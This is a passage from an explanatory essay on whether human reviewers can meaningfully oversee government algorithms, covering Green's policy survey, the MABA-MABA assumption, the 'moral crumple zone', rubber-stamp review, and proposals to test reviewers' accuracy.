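Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on governments' use of algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, which generally means that reviewers can disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all the relevant information.

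According to Green, these policies are based on the unsupported assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Restrictions on fully automated decisions do not cover many of the most disputed cases, because a person already makes the final decision in most criminal justice and child-welfare systems. Elsewhere, an agency may try to avoid the restrictions by adding someone who approves everything. Regulators say this does not count as human involvement, but they may find it hard to prove that it is happening, because a high approval rate alone does not show carelessness.

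Letting officials overrule the algorithm does not solve the problem if they overrule it in the wrong cases. Green cites studies in which people rejected accurate predictions and followed inaccurate ones.

Green also argues that a human reviewer can make a bad algorithm seem acceptable. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect, but allowed judges to consider its scores in sentencing as long as they could decide how much weight to give them. This freedom does little to protect defendants if judges can't tell which scores are wrong, but it makes the program easier to justify and shifts responsibility from the people who bought and built it to the people who use it.

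Green says the "vast majority" of research shows that people can't oversee algorithms reliably, but there are important exceptions. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers used their own records to correct many of their tool's errors. In some experiments, people who were better than the AI at a task also improved on its results. These exceptions support Green's objection to requiring a reviewer everywhere, because a law can require a reviewer without ensuring that the reviewer has better information or more skill.

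### The MABA-MABA trap

A system that includes both a person and a machine may combine their weaknesses and add new ones, such as a confusing display or a badly timed handover. Crootof and colleagues explain why adding a person can still seem like an obvious solution. Engineers have long made lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA. Machines are better at repetitive tasks, for example, and people are better at making sense of complicated situations. These lists can lead people to assume that a system with both will have the strengths of each.

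A self-driving car may follow a motorway well but fail to recognise debris on the road. A person would probably recognise it, so a lawmaker might require the car to hand over control when it meets something unfamiliar. But the driver may not be watching, and the handover may come too late. American road safety investigators found 16 cases in which Tesla's Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before a crash, which is too little time for a driver to assess the road and steer around an obstacle.

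Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system, as they say regulators have done with railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. For a self-driving car, this could mean requiring the car to alert the driver early enough for them to assess the situation before taking over. They do not argue for or against leaving decisions to machines.

They also want lawmakers to state what the person is there to do. They describe nine kinds of role, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. Some of these roles can conflict. The official in the housing office might need an hour to listen to the woman and write a proper explanation. If the law also expects the official to correct the program's errors in 50 other cases that day, the official won't have time to do both well.

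### Who takes the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the operator nearest an accident may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker, even if the operator had little control over what happened. The Patriot officer who faced a reprimand over the lost F-18 is a partial example, because commanders had improvised the confusing launch procedure.

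The law can encourage companies to put people in this position. Crootof and colleagues cite the legal scholar Ryan Calo's observation that judges tend to hold the person in the loop responsible rather than the machine. A carmaker therefore has a financial reason to return control to the driver just before a crash, when doing so is most dangerous. Crootof and colleagues suspect that Tesla may have intended this, and cite a report that its chief executive, Elon Musk, often defended the company by saying Autopilot was off at the moment of impact. The timing alone doesn't prove intent, since software may also return control because it can no longer handle the situation.

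Without a human operator, the company could still avoid responsibility by blaming an unforeseeable fault. A fairer rule would hold operators responsible only for what they could reasonably have prevented, and the organisation responsible for the staffing, training and equipment that limited them.

### What can a rubber stamp achieve?

If the official in the housing office approves every recommendation without reading it, the office can say that a human made each decision, but the requirement does not achieve most of its purposes.

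| Reason for requiring a person | What the official provides without reading | What the official would need |
|---|---|---|
| Someone answerable | A name to blame | Time and information to find a mistake, and authority to refuse |
| A chance to contest | Nothing | The woman's side of the story, and authority to reverse the decision |
| Respect for the person | The appearance of attention | Time to consider her circumstances |
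| Context | Nothing | Facts that the program lacks, and permission to act on them |
| A slower process | A delay | A delay long enough for somebody to raise an objection |
| Public acceptance | Acceptance, until people learn how the review works | A review that deserves their trust |

Even when the reviewer approves decisions without checking them, the requirement can therefore provide someone to blame, a delay and some public confidence. All three may be useful to the office, but only the delay is likely to help the woman, and only if she hears about the decision before her payments stop.

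Authority has to exist in practice as well as on paper. An official who must write a page of justification for each refusal, but nothing for each approval, has a strong reason to approve. So does an official whose manager counts only completed cases.

Reviewing only contested decisions may serve some of these reasons better than approving every decision. Suppose the office makes 10,000 decisions a month and an official spends one minute on each, which takes about 167 hours. If 200 people contest their decisions, the same hours would allow 50 minutes per person, enough to listen to them and check the records.

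But Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, and that a remedy may take a long time. A woman who loses her housing benefit could be evicted before anyone hears her appeal. Appeals would work better if the office explained them clearly and kept paying until it had decided each one, though it would then pay some people who were not entitled to the money. An appeal is not enough if the harm is irreversible.

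### Proving that oversight works

Green proposes that an agency wanting to use an algorithm for important decisions first explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable, with evidence that it would improve people's decisions and that the proposed human oversight would work. The agency would publish this explanation and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it was untrustworthy or violated fundamental rights.

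The FDA's guidance takes a small step in this direction by saying that developers may in some cases need usability testing to find out whether clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. But it does not define a passing result, and a clinician who can review the advice during a test may not do so on a busy ward. The EU's Article 14 requires effective oversight without setting a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. According to Data Protection Report, the delay to the high-risk rules gives the EU time to publish standards for complying with them, and those standards could include such a test.

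Planted errors can test reviewers' accuracy, but an agency would need other measures for the other reasons for requiring a human. It could track how often appeals change a decision, how long people wait for a hearing, and whether reviewers who refuse many recommendations suffer for it at work. It could also interview the people affected to find out whether they felt listened to.

Such tests cost money, and a small agency might struggle to run one large enough to be useful. Delaying the algorithm's use can also do harm if the algorithm is better than the officials it would assist. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. An agency could reduce this harm by running the algorithm alongside its existing process for a few months, without letting it affect decisions, while testing whether reviewers can find the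 algorithm's mistakes.
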